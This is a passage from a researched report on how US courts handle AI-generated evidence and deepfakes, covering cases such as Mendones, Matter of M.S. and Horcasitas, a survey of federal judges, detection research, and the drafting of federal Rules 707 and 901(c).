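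The answers differ by only about 0.3%, which would rarely change the outcome of a case, but a spreadsheet would have given the same figure every time. Schopf also found the expert's report unreliable for other reasons. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should hold a *Frye* hearing on it. Like the ruling in *Puloka*, his ruling came from a trial court and does not bind other judges.

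### Face recognition stays out of sight

Face recognition programs compare a picture of an unknown person with a database and return a list of similar faces. Police have used them for years, but judges have seldom had to decide whether a match is admissible, because prosecutors rarely offer one as evidence. Instead, police usually treat the match as a tip and show the matched person's photograph to a witness, and prosecutors offer the witness's identification at trial.

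Undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida, photographed a man who sold them $50 of crack cocaine, and a face recognition program suggested he was Willie Lynch. The program rated the match at one star, and the analyst who ran the search did not know how many stars were possible. Lynch sought the other faces the program had returned. In 2018 an appeal court upheld his conviction, reasoning that he could not show that any of those people looked like him, although he had never seen their pictures.

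Judges who have considered whether face recognition matches are reliable have doubted them. In *People v. Reyes* (2020), a New York trial judge let police use face recognition to find a burglary suspect but remarked that experts did not agree it was reliable enough to identify anyone at trial. The polygraph is in much the same position. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court followed the reasoning in its earlier ruling on DNA software and ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the program, its error rates and the quality of the picture searched.

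Disclosure matters because a bad match can distort the evidence gathered after it. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches after a program matched blurred shop footage to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on the footage then picked him out of a set of photographs. Prosecutors dropped the case, so no judge ruled on the match.

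### A dead man speaks at sentencing

The first appeals court ruling on an AI recreation of a victim came from Arizona in 2026. Christopher Pelkey died in a road-rage shooting in 2021, and a jury convicted Gabriel Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother forgave his killer in words she had written. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the likeness began by explaining that AI had recreated it, but the script also called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey had been.

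Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video and felt its forgiveness was genuine. He imposed the longest term available, ten and a half years, though the prosecution had asked for nine and the defence for seven. Maura Grossman, a professor who studies AI in the courts, saw no major legal or ethical problem at the time. She told NPR that the video's effect was more limited because it went before a judge and not a jury (OPB, *After an Arizona man was shot*, 2025).

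Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state and the victim's family argued on appeal that the video was plainly the sister's work and no different from other videos families show at sentencing. Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, so he had to show a fundamental error, which is hard to do. In *State v. Horcasitas* (30 September 2026), the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence.

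The three judges accepted the real footage of Pelkey in the video. They rejected the rest because it presented what his sister imagined he would say as his own words. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, notes that telling the court the video was artificial did not cure this problem. The judges compared the video with the photographs in *State v. Rose*, which showed the sentencing court a murdered police officer's children at his grave. The photographs had come close to being unfair, but they recorded real events.

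Wales may still read the same script aloud at the new hearing. The court objected to Pelkey appearing to speak, not to the sentiment, so its objection would not cover a relative who says openly what she believes the victim would have wanted. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that photography had needed about 15 years and five landmark cases to gain acceptance. American courts took closer to 25 years, counted from the first cases. The comparison also supports the judges more than Wales, because photographs needed a witness to vouch for them, and nobody could swear that Pelkey had said the words in the video.

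### *Mendones*: a fake that looked like one

The best-documented deepfake in an American court case appeared in a housing dispute in Alameda County, California. The plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* had no lawyer, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. They submitted video statements from supposed witnesses to support their request for judgment without a trial. Two of the videos, exhibits 6A and 6C, showed a woman identified as Geri Haas. A third exhibit seemed to be a genuine recording of her.

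Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared the videos. The woman in the first two had a different accent and rhythm of speech, a flat voice and little expression. Her mouth did not match the words, and the picture looped. Another exhibit, an image from a doorbell camera, showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. At a hearing in June 2025, EDRM recounts, Maridol Mendones, one of the plaintiffs, said that some of the witnesses had died or that she could not reach them.

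The file's metadata, the hidden data about how and when a device made it, then contradicted the plaintiffs' explanation, which depended on AI features built into the phone. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake videos and images lead to terminating sanctions* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that the metadata for exhibit 6A listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Apple introduced those features only with iOS 18, and they needed at least an iPhone 15 Pro. The judge noted that this assumed the metadata were true, since anyone can edit them.

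Kolakowski dismissed the whole case on 9 September 2025 as a penalty, and in November she refused to reconsider, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that she lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them. Capra, the federal rules drafter, covered the case in an April 2026 memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules and thought the video was one of the worst deepfakes ever. The judge spotted it by eye, with a genuine recording of the same woman available for comparison. A better fake, or a fake of a witness with no other recording, would have been much harder to catch.

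### When matching the furniture is not enough

In *Matter of M.S.* (17 February 2026), New York's highest court went further than any other court in Capra's memo. A family court had received videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The furniture and other details matched the room where the abuse had supposedly happened. By four votes to three, the Court of Appeals held that this match did not authenticate the videos. The majority reasoned that people who fabricate video usually start from real pictures of real places, so accurate surroundings prove little. It also noted that someone with technical skill had had custody of the videos.

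Courts had relied on this kind of matching for decades. In *Tatum*, the 1961 shop-camera case, the clerk only had to recognise the shop, because nobody could easily have put a stranger into the scene. The New York majority has a point that this inference is now weaker. But Judge Singas, dissenting, objected that the only evidence of fakery was one person's technical ability to produce it. She asked what expert a party would now need whenever an opponent claimed that evidence was a deepfake. She preferred the draft federal Rule 901(c), which would require the opponent to produce some evidence of fabrication first. Judge Troutman, also dissenting, asked how a party could ever disprove a baseless accusation if surrounding details no longer counted.

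Iowa's Court of Appeals took the same approach as the dissenters that year. In *State v. Amyda*, a man accused of sexual abuse said that a video of the act might be a deepfake. The court found nothing in the record or the video to support him. It upheld the video's admission and treated his theory as a question of how much weight the video deserved.

Federal judges have also seen more accusations of fakery than proven fakes, and four cases from 2026 in Capra's memo show how differently they respond:

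| Case | What the challenger claimed | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
| *DeMissie v. Ford* (Nevada) | A casino and the police had inserted words he never said. His evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the footage | Watched the footage, read statements from a police administrator and a forensic analyst, and found no alteration |
| *United States v. Martinez* (California) | AI had fabricated or altered wiretap recordings, so he should be able to inspect the equipment | Refused the inspection, because prosecutors could prove the system accurate and he could argue forgery to the jury |
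| *Burnley v. Valentin* (Virginia) | A recorded phone call about a settlement was not his voice | Held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness knew the voice |
| *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia* (Pennsylvania) | Police had used AI to alter body-camera video of his arrest | Disposed of the claims on grounds of timing and procedure, without deciding whether the video was genuine |

None of the four challengers succeeded. The ruling in *Burnley* is the weakest. Since *Boyne City* in 1906, courts have let a witness who knows a sound authenticate a recording of it, but a good voice clone is designed to deceive that witness. Capra made the same criticism. He also thought the court in *Martinez* was wrong to leave an unsupported accusation to the jury.

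### What 931 federal judges reported

Capra had found no reported deepfake cases for some of his earlier memos, and the committee wanted to know whether the problem was real. On 15 January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, sent a survey to all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and to two specialist courts. By the time it closed on 30 January, 931 (45%) had replied.

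Fifteen judges said that a party had challenged a video, photograph or recording in their court as a deepfake. Ten had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Nine of the thirteen district and magistrate judges in this group had seen challenges only in civil cases.

Judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge were more likely to want a new rule than those who had. Of the 889 without experience who answered the question, 55% wanted to amend the authentication rules to deal with deepfakes, compared with five of the fifteen with experience. Fifteen judges are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the difference suggests that some of the demand comes from worry about future cases. The judges without experience agreed more on procedure, with 82% wanting the challenger to offer some support for a claim of fakery before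 they looked into it. Most often they wanted a sworn statement or similar minimal evidence, or at least a reason for the suspicion. Only 3% of those who described the support they wanted would require an expert.

The researchers could trace only four of the disputes. In one, the expert report challenging a video arrived too late for the judge to use. Another concerned a zoomed-in clip and did not involve fabrication. The court's file contained no record of a third.

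The fourth was the most serious. An informant gave federal investigators false audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury in Texas indicted an innocent person because of it. Prosecutors later dropped that case without giving a reason. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details emerged only at his sentencing. The researchers cite the audio transcript of the hearing in *United States v. Hernandez*, in the Western District of Texas, with a date of 21 January 2026. They neither say nor show that AI was involved, and the informant might have staged or edited the recordings by older means. The case does establish that fabricated recordings got past investigators, prosecutors and a grand jury, and that a search of the earlier case's file would not have revealed the fabrication.

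### Why the count may be too low

The survey counted accusations, so it missed fakes that nobody suspected. Lawyers who do suspect a fake may settle, withdraw the exhibit or raise the matter without a written motion. More than half the judges did not reply, but those who had encountered a deepfake were perhaps the most likely to reply, which would make the estimate too high. Some challenges, like those in the four federal cases above, concern evidence that is probably genuine.

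The biggest omission is the state courts, which hear most family disputes and applications for protective orders. Judges often decide those applications quickly, on evidence from one side. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice in a threatening message and that any judge in the country would sign the order. Erica Yew, a California trial judge, also told NBC News that she knew of no place where courts could record the fakes they encountered and thought there were many more than the public heard about.

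Insurers, who see claims that never reach a courtroom, report a faster rise. The forensic examiner Lars Daniel quotes a British loss adjuster who reported a 300% increase in suspected fake documents in early 2023. These were suspected rather than confirmed fakes, and not all of them would have involved AI.

### People do badly at spotting fakes

The authentication rules are based on the assumption that jurors can usually tell real from fake once they have heard the evidence. In a 2024 review of 56 studies with about 86,000 participants, Diel and colleagues found that people told real from fake with an average accuracy of 55.5%, which was not reliably better than chance (50%).

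Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text into authentic and AI-generated (Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). Overall, they did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They were at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text.

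Participants too often accepted synthetic images and recordings as real and dismissed genuine video and text as fake. Legal training did not help. Participants were most confident about the kind of material they judged least accurately. Finishing the task lowered their confidence, but by much less than their poor results warranted.

A score below chance depends on which items the researchers chose, because polished fakes and odd-looking genuine clips would lower anyone's score. At trial, jurors normally also hear from a witness and from an opponent with reasons to attack the clip, and they learn the file's history. The study is therefore a fair test of judging by eye and ear, the method that succeeded in *Mendones*, but a weaker test of the whole trial process.

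In 2025 Barrington, Cooper and Farid reported in *Scientific Reports* that listeners judged an AI clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. The listeners did not know the speakers, so a spouse or colleague might do better. Even so, the result makes it hard to justify relying on recognition alone, as the judge in *Burnley* did.

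### Software does well until the fakes change

Detection programs look for traces that generators leave, such as odd textures, lighting or breathing. They learn these from examples, so they tend to fail on fakes from newer generators. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, more than 56 hours of audio and nearly 2,000 images that had circulated in 2024. The leading openly available detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on accuracy than on older test sets, depending on the medium. Commercial programs did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts.

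Chatbots are worse at identifying AI-generated video. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested three of them on videos made with OpenAI's Sora, after removing the visible watermark with a free tool. Grok failed to identify 95% of the videos as AI-generated, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. With the watermark in place, Grok missed 30%, ChatGPT 7.5% and Gemini none. General chatbots are the tools a lawyer or juror is most likely to try, though they are not forensic tools.

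Even a good detector can mislead a court that does not know how common fakes are. Suppose a program flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine files, and 1% of all exhibits are fake. Among 10,000 exhibits, it will flag 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so about 15% of the flagged exhibits are fake. If a court uses the program only on exhibits that there is already good reason to suspect, and half of those are fake, about 95% of the flagged exhibits are fake. A detector is therefore much more useful after someone has found a reason for doubt than as a routine screen.

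Daniel, who has examined digital evidence for more than sixteen years, relies more on the device than on the picture. On a phone, a genuine photograph is stored among thousands of others, with a matching file number, creation time and entry in the system's records. A threatening message that exists only as a screenshot, with nothing in the phone's message database or backups, is probably false. Examining the phone fails to expose a fake that somebody has photographed on a screen, because the phone then holds a genuine photograph of it. The examination is also expensive, and it is impossible when a party has only a copy from social media.

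### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage someone gains by calling genuine evidence fake. This advantage grows as the public learns what AI can do, even in cases that involve no deepfakes.

The family of Walter Huang, who died in a crash while using Tesla's driving software, wanted the company to confirm recorded statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers refused, arguing that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker found this deeply troubling because it would let any famous person disown his public statements, and she provisionally ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

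An accusation that evidence is fake can help the party making it even when it fails, because the other side has to spend money responding. The plaintiff in *DeMissie* offered little more than a jolt in the footage, but the defendants responded with a statement from an administrator and a report by a forensic analyst, and the judge watched the video. Judge Yew worries that this could quietly shift the burden of proof, so that a defendant has to show that a video is false.

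Most research on how audiences respond when real evidence is falsely called fake comes from politics. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) describes experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real scandals. When the politician falsely called the story misinformation, support rose among people who had read about the scandal, but hardly at all among those who had seen it on video. The video result is reassuring, but the experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available. Participants in Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's study rejected too much genuine video even though no lawyer had urged them to. Evidence on jurors in actual trials is thin. Amyda told the court throughout his trial that the video was fake, but the argument failed.

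Judges already have the power to limit unsupported claims that evidence is fake. In 2019 a federal appeal court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration showing how easily someone could fake a text message, because the defendant had not connected it to his own case. In 2021 a federal judge in New York overturned a verdict for the defence after the defence lawyer had told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were manufactured.

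Edward Cheng, a law professor, doubts that courts need more than this. He argues that if fakes become common, jurors will stop trusting video on its own and will judge it by the witness who presents it, as they judge other evidence. Capra replied that many jurors would be fooled in the meantime, and that general distrust would hurt genuine videos as much as false ones. Cheng's prediction resembles the rule that judges made for photographs in the 1880s, but it offers little help with footage from a security camera that nobody was watching.

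### Signing a picture when the camera takes it

Signed provenance data would address the problem of the unwatched camera by having the device sign the hash of each picture. In the toy example from digital forensics, a file containing the figure 4025 had the hash value 33. Suppose the camera holds a secret number, 77, and its maker publishes two others, 5 and 119. The camera raises 33 to the 77th power, divides by 119, and attaches the remainder, 101, as its signature. Anyone can check the signature by raising 101 to the fifth power and dividing by 119, which leaves a remainder of 33, the hash of the file. If a forger changes the figure to 4052, the hash becomes 51 and no longer matches the signature, and the forger needs the secret number to make a new one. The secret is easy to work out with numbers this small, but real keys are far too long for that.

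The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology companies, publishes the main standard for recording where a picture came from. Its "Content Credentials" attach a signed record of which device took the picture, when, and how it was edited. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined the coalition or related efforts, and the US National Security Agency endorsed the approach in January 2025.

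Most pictures that reach a court carry no such record. Websites and messaging services often strip the data when someone uploads a file. Nearly every genuine photograph lacks a signature, so for now a missing one is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. A signature proves only that the camera took the picture, and a camera can sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen. Even that proof depends on the reliability of the devices that hold the keys. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign an image it had not taken.

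AI companies can mark their own output instead. In a NewsGuard test, Gemini recognised all five Google-made images, even without the visible watermark. But such marks help only with generators whose makers add them, and a forger can use a generator without them.

### The dates

The table counts years from 2017, when the word "deepfake" came into use. It lists rulings on acknowledged AI evidence without a year count because that evidence has no single starting point. Face recognition, for example, is decades older than chatbots.

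| Step | Date | Years from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enhanced video excluded (*Puloka*) | 2024 | n/a |
| Chatbot calculation rejected (*Weber*) | 2024 | n/a |
| Case dismissed over deepfake testimony (*Mendones*) | 2025 | 8 |
| Ruling on deepfake risk by a state's highest court (*Matter of M.S.*) | 2026 | 9 |
| Sentence vacated over an AI likeness of a victim (*Horcasitas*) | 2026 | n/a |
| Settled standard for deepfakes | None by December 2026 | 9 so far |

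## Attempts to write rules for AI evidence, 2023 to 2026

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules began studying AI in October 2023, when American judges had seen very little evidence made with it. By December 2026 it had drafted two rules but adopted neither. Draft Rule 707 covers acknowledged AI evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, and draft Rule 901(c) covers suspected deepfakes. Some states and foreign courts have acted in the meantime, mostly with narrower measures.

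### From a study to a published proposal

The committee started with two symposia, in Minneapolis and Washington, largely to explain the technology to members who did not use it. Members disagreed early on about whether they needed to do anything. In April 2024 Judge Richard Sullivan doubted that AI evidence was the crisis some people described and thought judges might already have the tools to handle it.

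The committee acted first on acknowledged AI evidence. According to *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8-1 on 2 May 2025 to publish Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The Standing Committee agreed on 10 June, and the public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

The published rule covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would have counted as expert testimony if a person had given it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702. The rule exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

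Proskauer repeats the committee's example of a malpractice suit in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a physician missed a diagnosis. Rule 702 already requires the judge to check that the program is reliable if a radiologist relies on the report in testimony, but no rule clearly requires that check if a clerk merely submits a printout. The clerk would only have to meet the lenient authentication standard of Rule 901(b)(9). The committee preferred a new rule to another change to Rule 702, which applies to all experts and had been amended in 2023.

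Furman explains that the committee never assumed the published rule would go forward. It hoped the comments would show whether courts needed a rule. The committee next met in November 2025, online, during a government shutdown that members blamed for slowing their work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*. At that meeting, Furman suggested the survey of federal judges about deepfakes. The members also tentatively endorsed a jury instruction on machine evidence like the one judges may give about experts, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025).

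### Fifty-nine comments

The committee held two public hearings in January 2026. Five witnesses spoke at the first, and Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) describes the lawyers as sceptical. Of the 59 written comments, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover a fax, an email or a plain copy of a phone's contents. Others found the exemption for simple instruments too vague. A more basic objection was that the rule might make matters worse. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, approved of the aim in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) but warned that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. Several commenters similarly feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an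 expert would encourage parties to do without experts.

Whether that fear is justified depends on what judges do now. Rule 707 would raise the standard if they let a technician read out a program's conclusion, but if they already require an expert, it would give parties a way around that requirement. The committee heard conflicting accounts of current practice. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department said that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges could already demand an expert through their general power to control how parties present evidence. She preferred to have no Rule 707. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed that the problem had arrived, especially in criminal cases.

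Owens used phone data to show when evidence might need an expert. Police often copy a phone with tools from Cellebrite, and she accepted that a straight copy may not need one. But if an AI tool then searches the copy for patterns or infers who is connected to whom, the result is an opinion of the kind an expert would normally give. The legal scholar Andrea Roth added that a judge could currently admit such an analysis through a lay witness with no check on its reliability.

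The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed proposed Rule 707 in a February 2026 letter, arguing that AI output often does an expert's job and should face the same scrutiny. Its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* summarizes the letter. Other supporters of regulation wanted a different test. In the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), one witness objected that Rule 707 would leave every reader to work out how language about human experts applies to models and algorithms. The witness wanted the committee to write standards for machines directly, even if that took longer.

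Capra, who drafts the committee's proposals, advised against separate standards because experts often rely on AI themselves, and Rule 702 already covers them. Under a separate test for machines, the same program's output would be held to one standard when an expert presented it and another when it was offered without an expert. His argument is persuasive for the four general requirements, but the committee can still add questions specific to AI, as the redraft does in its explanatory note.

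### The redraft of May 2026

Capra prepared three versions of the rule after the comments closed. The first always required an expert to show the judge that the AI was reliable. The second normally required one but left room for other proof. The third also required the expert to testify at trial, which would have made the rule almost the same as Rule 702. Members preferred the second version.

| Point | August 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
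|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence | A product of artificial intelligence |
| Reliability test | A reference to Rule 702 | The four requirements written out |
| Expert to show reliability | Not mentioned | Ordinarily required |
| Notice to the other side | Only in the explanatory note | In the rule itself |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge may treat as common knowledge |
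| Definition of AI | None | Taken from a 2020 Act of Congress |

Both texts apply only when no expert testifies and the output would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. The party offering the output must show that it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

Suppose a shop camera films a thief from above at night, and a police technician wants to tell the jury that a program matched the face to the defendant. The technician knows which button to press but not how the program works. The redraft would normally require the prosecution to bring in someone who could explain how the program reliably produced the match. In "exceptional circumstances," the prosecution could use other proof instead, such as validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

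Under the draft note, the judge would consider whether the training data represented people like the defendant and whether anyone has tested the program on pictures as poor as the one in the case. The judge would also consider whether the program keeps records that would let someone repeat the search, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the defence can get access to it. The last question is whether the defence has received the kind of information it would receive about a human expert's conclusion. In the Florida face recognition case, Willie Lynch never saw the other faces the program had suggested, which would probably count against the prosecution on that question.

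Some AI systems produce results that nobody can explain. The note advises judges to exclude their output in most cases, but lets a proponent overcome this with an expert who describes the training and studies that show few errors. Courts have treated DNA mixture software in much the same way, relying more on tests with known samples than on reviewing the code.

An expert who satisfies the judge does not have to appear before the jury, so the opponent may have no one to cross-examine. The note suggests telling jurors that machine output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. This warning is a weak substitute for cross-examination, but the opponent could also call an expert or point to earlier inconsistent results.

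The notice clause requires the proponent to warn the other side early enough to give it a fair chance to respond. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a party may not know before trial that it will need an expert. She also read "provide" in the expert clause as allowing an expert to submit a sworn statement instead of attending a hearing.

The definition may be the hardest part to get right. It covers machine-based systems that can, for objectives people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Read literally, it includes the estimated arrival time on a car's navigation screen. Most such output would not count as expert opinion, and judges can already treat some of it, such as distances on Google Maps, as common knowledge. Shapiro was still uneasy because her department uses a different definition, many ordinary forensic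 tools combine AI with other software, and she thought judges would disagree about what was common knowledge. Roth expected some uncertainty until courts agreed on which tools were safe to exempt.

### Hearsay as a different answer

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that American evidence law can cope with most AI evidence, according to the abstract of his article reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Experts must already show that their tools are reliable, and courts can deter and detect forgeries. He sees a gap in the rules for ordinary witnesses, since none squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, but he would close it with an existing rule.

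Bellin proposes treating AI output as hearsay. A court would then normally exclude it unless an exception applied, without first having to examine how the program worked. Furman's committee doubts that the hearsay rule covers AI output, and many courts already hold that machine-generated records are not hearsay, so Bellin's approach would require courts to distinguish a chatbot's conclusion from a phone company's call log. The approach would work well for the example of the police officer and ChatGPT, but output from a well-tested program would need an exception, and judges would then have to decide how reliable a program must be to qualify.

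### A deepfake rule kept in reserve

The committee agreed on two principles for deepfakes. An opponent should not be able to force an inquiry just by calling an exhibit fake. But if the opponent produces real evidence of fakery, the proponent should have to meet a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. Draft Rule 901(c) turns these principles into two steps.

1. The opponent must present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part.
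2. If the opponent does so, the judge may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

The opponent must also give reasonable notice before trial unless the judge excuses it. The draft also applies to self-authenticating evidence, such as newspapers and certified records. Generative AI means a system that imitates the features of its input data to create synthetic content, including text and images. Conventional forgeries, such as spliced tapes, would stay under the ordinary rule.

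Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, asked why the tool used to make a forgery should change the test it faces. Furman answered that AI fakes are very easy to make, very hard to detect and, as video or sound, unusually powerful with a jury. He wondered whether the rule should cover every kind of fake, which would also remove the need to define generative AI. Capra was reluctant because a broader rule would upset settled law, including the rules on social media pages.

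Grimm, the judge who wrote the *Lorraine* opinion, and Grossman, the professor who commented on the Pelkey video, had proposed their own deepfake rule, quoted in NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025), an article for court leaders. Its first step resembles the committee's. At the second, the party offering the item would have to show that its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger. This gives the judge more freedom than the committee's version, which deals only with authenticity, but the ruling could depend on how shocking or important a video is as well as on whether it is real.

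Committee members disagreed sharply in May 2026 about whether courts needed the draft. One argued that forgeries have always been hard to detect, that judges have long experience with them, and that anyone who knowingly offers a fake commits a crime. Another thought federal prosecutors were unlikely to offer deepfakes but could imagine a defendant introducing one without warning at trial to discredit a cooperating witness. Capra said the draft would protect the government better than current law then, because prosecutors could demand that the defence prove the video genuine.

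Shapiro feared that the rule would encourage accusations, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. She also doubted that judges would enforce the notice requirement against criminal defendants. Her hardest question was how an opponent could produce evidence of fabrication if nobody can detect a good deepfake. Capra answered that the evidence could come from outside the image itself, such as which device the file came from and whether it was stored among genuine files. He thought judges would improve with practice, unlike jurors, who usually see one case.

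In an experiment by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, legal training did not help people spot fakes, which supports Shapiro's doubts about judging by eye. But a judge applying the draft could also consider file records and expert reports, so Capra's case is stronger for exhibits with a traceable history than for a clip downloaded from a website.

Scholars also disagree. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts already had enough tools to handle deepfakes, and she still held that view in June 2026, according to Starling Lab (2026). Rebecca Wexler of Berkeley once opposed changing Rule 901 to address generative AI but now supports it, as Mitchell reports on a Berkeley law journal's site.

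The committee decided to keep the draft ready without publishing it. Members knew of few real cases, even after the survey of judges, but they also knew that technology moves faster than rule-making and wanted a text they could use as soon as they thought it necessary. Having a draft saves the time it takes to write one, but the public comment and approvals that follow alone take more than two years.

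### One video under both rules

Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for smashing up a kitchen. He offers a thirty-second video that seems to show her doing it, and a neighbour testifies that he recognises her and the room. The tenant says AI made the video.

Under the existing Rule 901, the judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find the video genuine. Capra told the committee that testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video is enough, even against a credible charge of fakery. The jury will therefore normally see the video, even if the judge thinks there is only a 30% chance that it is genuine, and the tenant can try to persuade the jurors that it is fake.

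Under draft Rule 901(c), the tenant's bare accusation would change nothing. The effect of a sworn statement that she was not there is less clear. Furman thought it might be enough to pass the first step, while Capra stressed that the judge would still have to find it sufficient. She would probably pass that step if she also had a door-entry log from her workplace for that evening and a forensic examiner's report that the landlord's phone, which supposedly made the video, had no trace of the file. The landlord would then have to persuade the judge that the video is authentic.

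The neighbour's testimony will not usually satisfy the judge at this stage, because a good fake would show the right face in the right room. The landlord could produce a backup from that night or call the person who filmed the video. If the judge then thinks the video is 60% likely to be genuine, the jury sees it, and the tenant can still argue that it is fake. Furman compared this to a confession, which a defendant can still tell the jury was coerced after the judge has admitted it.

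| What the tenant offers | Judge's view of the video | Existing Rule 901 | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an accusation | Not needed | Admitted | Admitted |
| Evidence of fabrication | 30% likely to be genuine | Normally admitted | Excluded |
| Evidence of fabrication | 60% likely to be genuine | Admitted | Admitted |

The two rules give different results only when the opponent has actual evidence and the judge still has doubts. Capra thought the draft would have changed the outcome in two cases. In *Burnley*, testimony from a witness who knew the voice would not have been enough to answer a credible challenge. In *Matter of M.S.*, the challenger would first have had to produce evidence of fabrication, which the dissenting judges thought was missing.

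### Boston and the calendar

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send either draft out for comment. Furman thought public comment on Rule 901(c) might produce useful information, and Capra cited the help the committee had received on Rule 707 from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. A member objected that the public expects the committee to be ready to adopt any rule it publishes. The committee chose instead to question outside experts in the autumn, with one panel of AI specialists and another of criminal and civil litigators. Furman acknowledged that this would delay the process by another year.

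The session took place in Boston on 15 October 2026, two weeks after Sullivan's term on the committee ended. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, had asked members in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether the rules were necessary and whether businesses could work with them as the technology changed. OpenAI warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfake evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause trouble for American courts. OpenAI's warning supports both Capra's case that jurors need protection and Shapiro's doubt that judges can provide it.

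By early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, which cited the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. The article does not report a vote to drop the rules. The Boston meeting could not have put either draft out for comment on its own, because the Standing Committee decides what to publish.

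If the Standing Committee published a redraft in August 2027, comments would close in February 2028. If every later body then agreed at the first opportunity, the rule would take effect on 1 December 2029, 28 months after publication and just over six years after the study began. Furman's calculation that publication in summer 2026 would have meant 1 December 2028 follows the same timeline. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests the wait may help by showing whether the problem is big enough to need a rule.

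Congress could act sooner, but in May 2026 the committee's staff knew of no pending bill that would directly affect the evidence rules. Federal agencies, which decide matters such as disability benefits under looser rules of evidence, may be able to act faster. A White House plan of July 2025 called for the Justice Department to guide agencies on adopting a deepfake standard like Rule 901(c), even though the department was telling the committee that its draft was not ready. The department has been asking the judges who hear agency cases, many brought by people without lawyers, whether it matters to them that a false medical report came from AI and not an ordinary word processor.

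### Three American states

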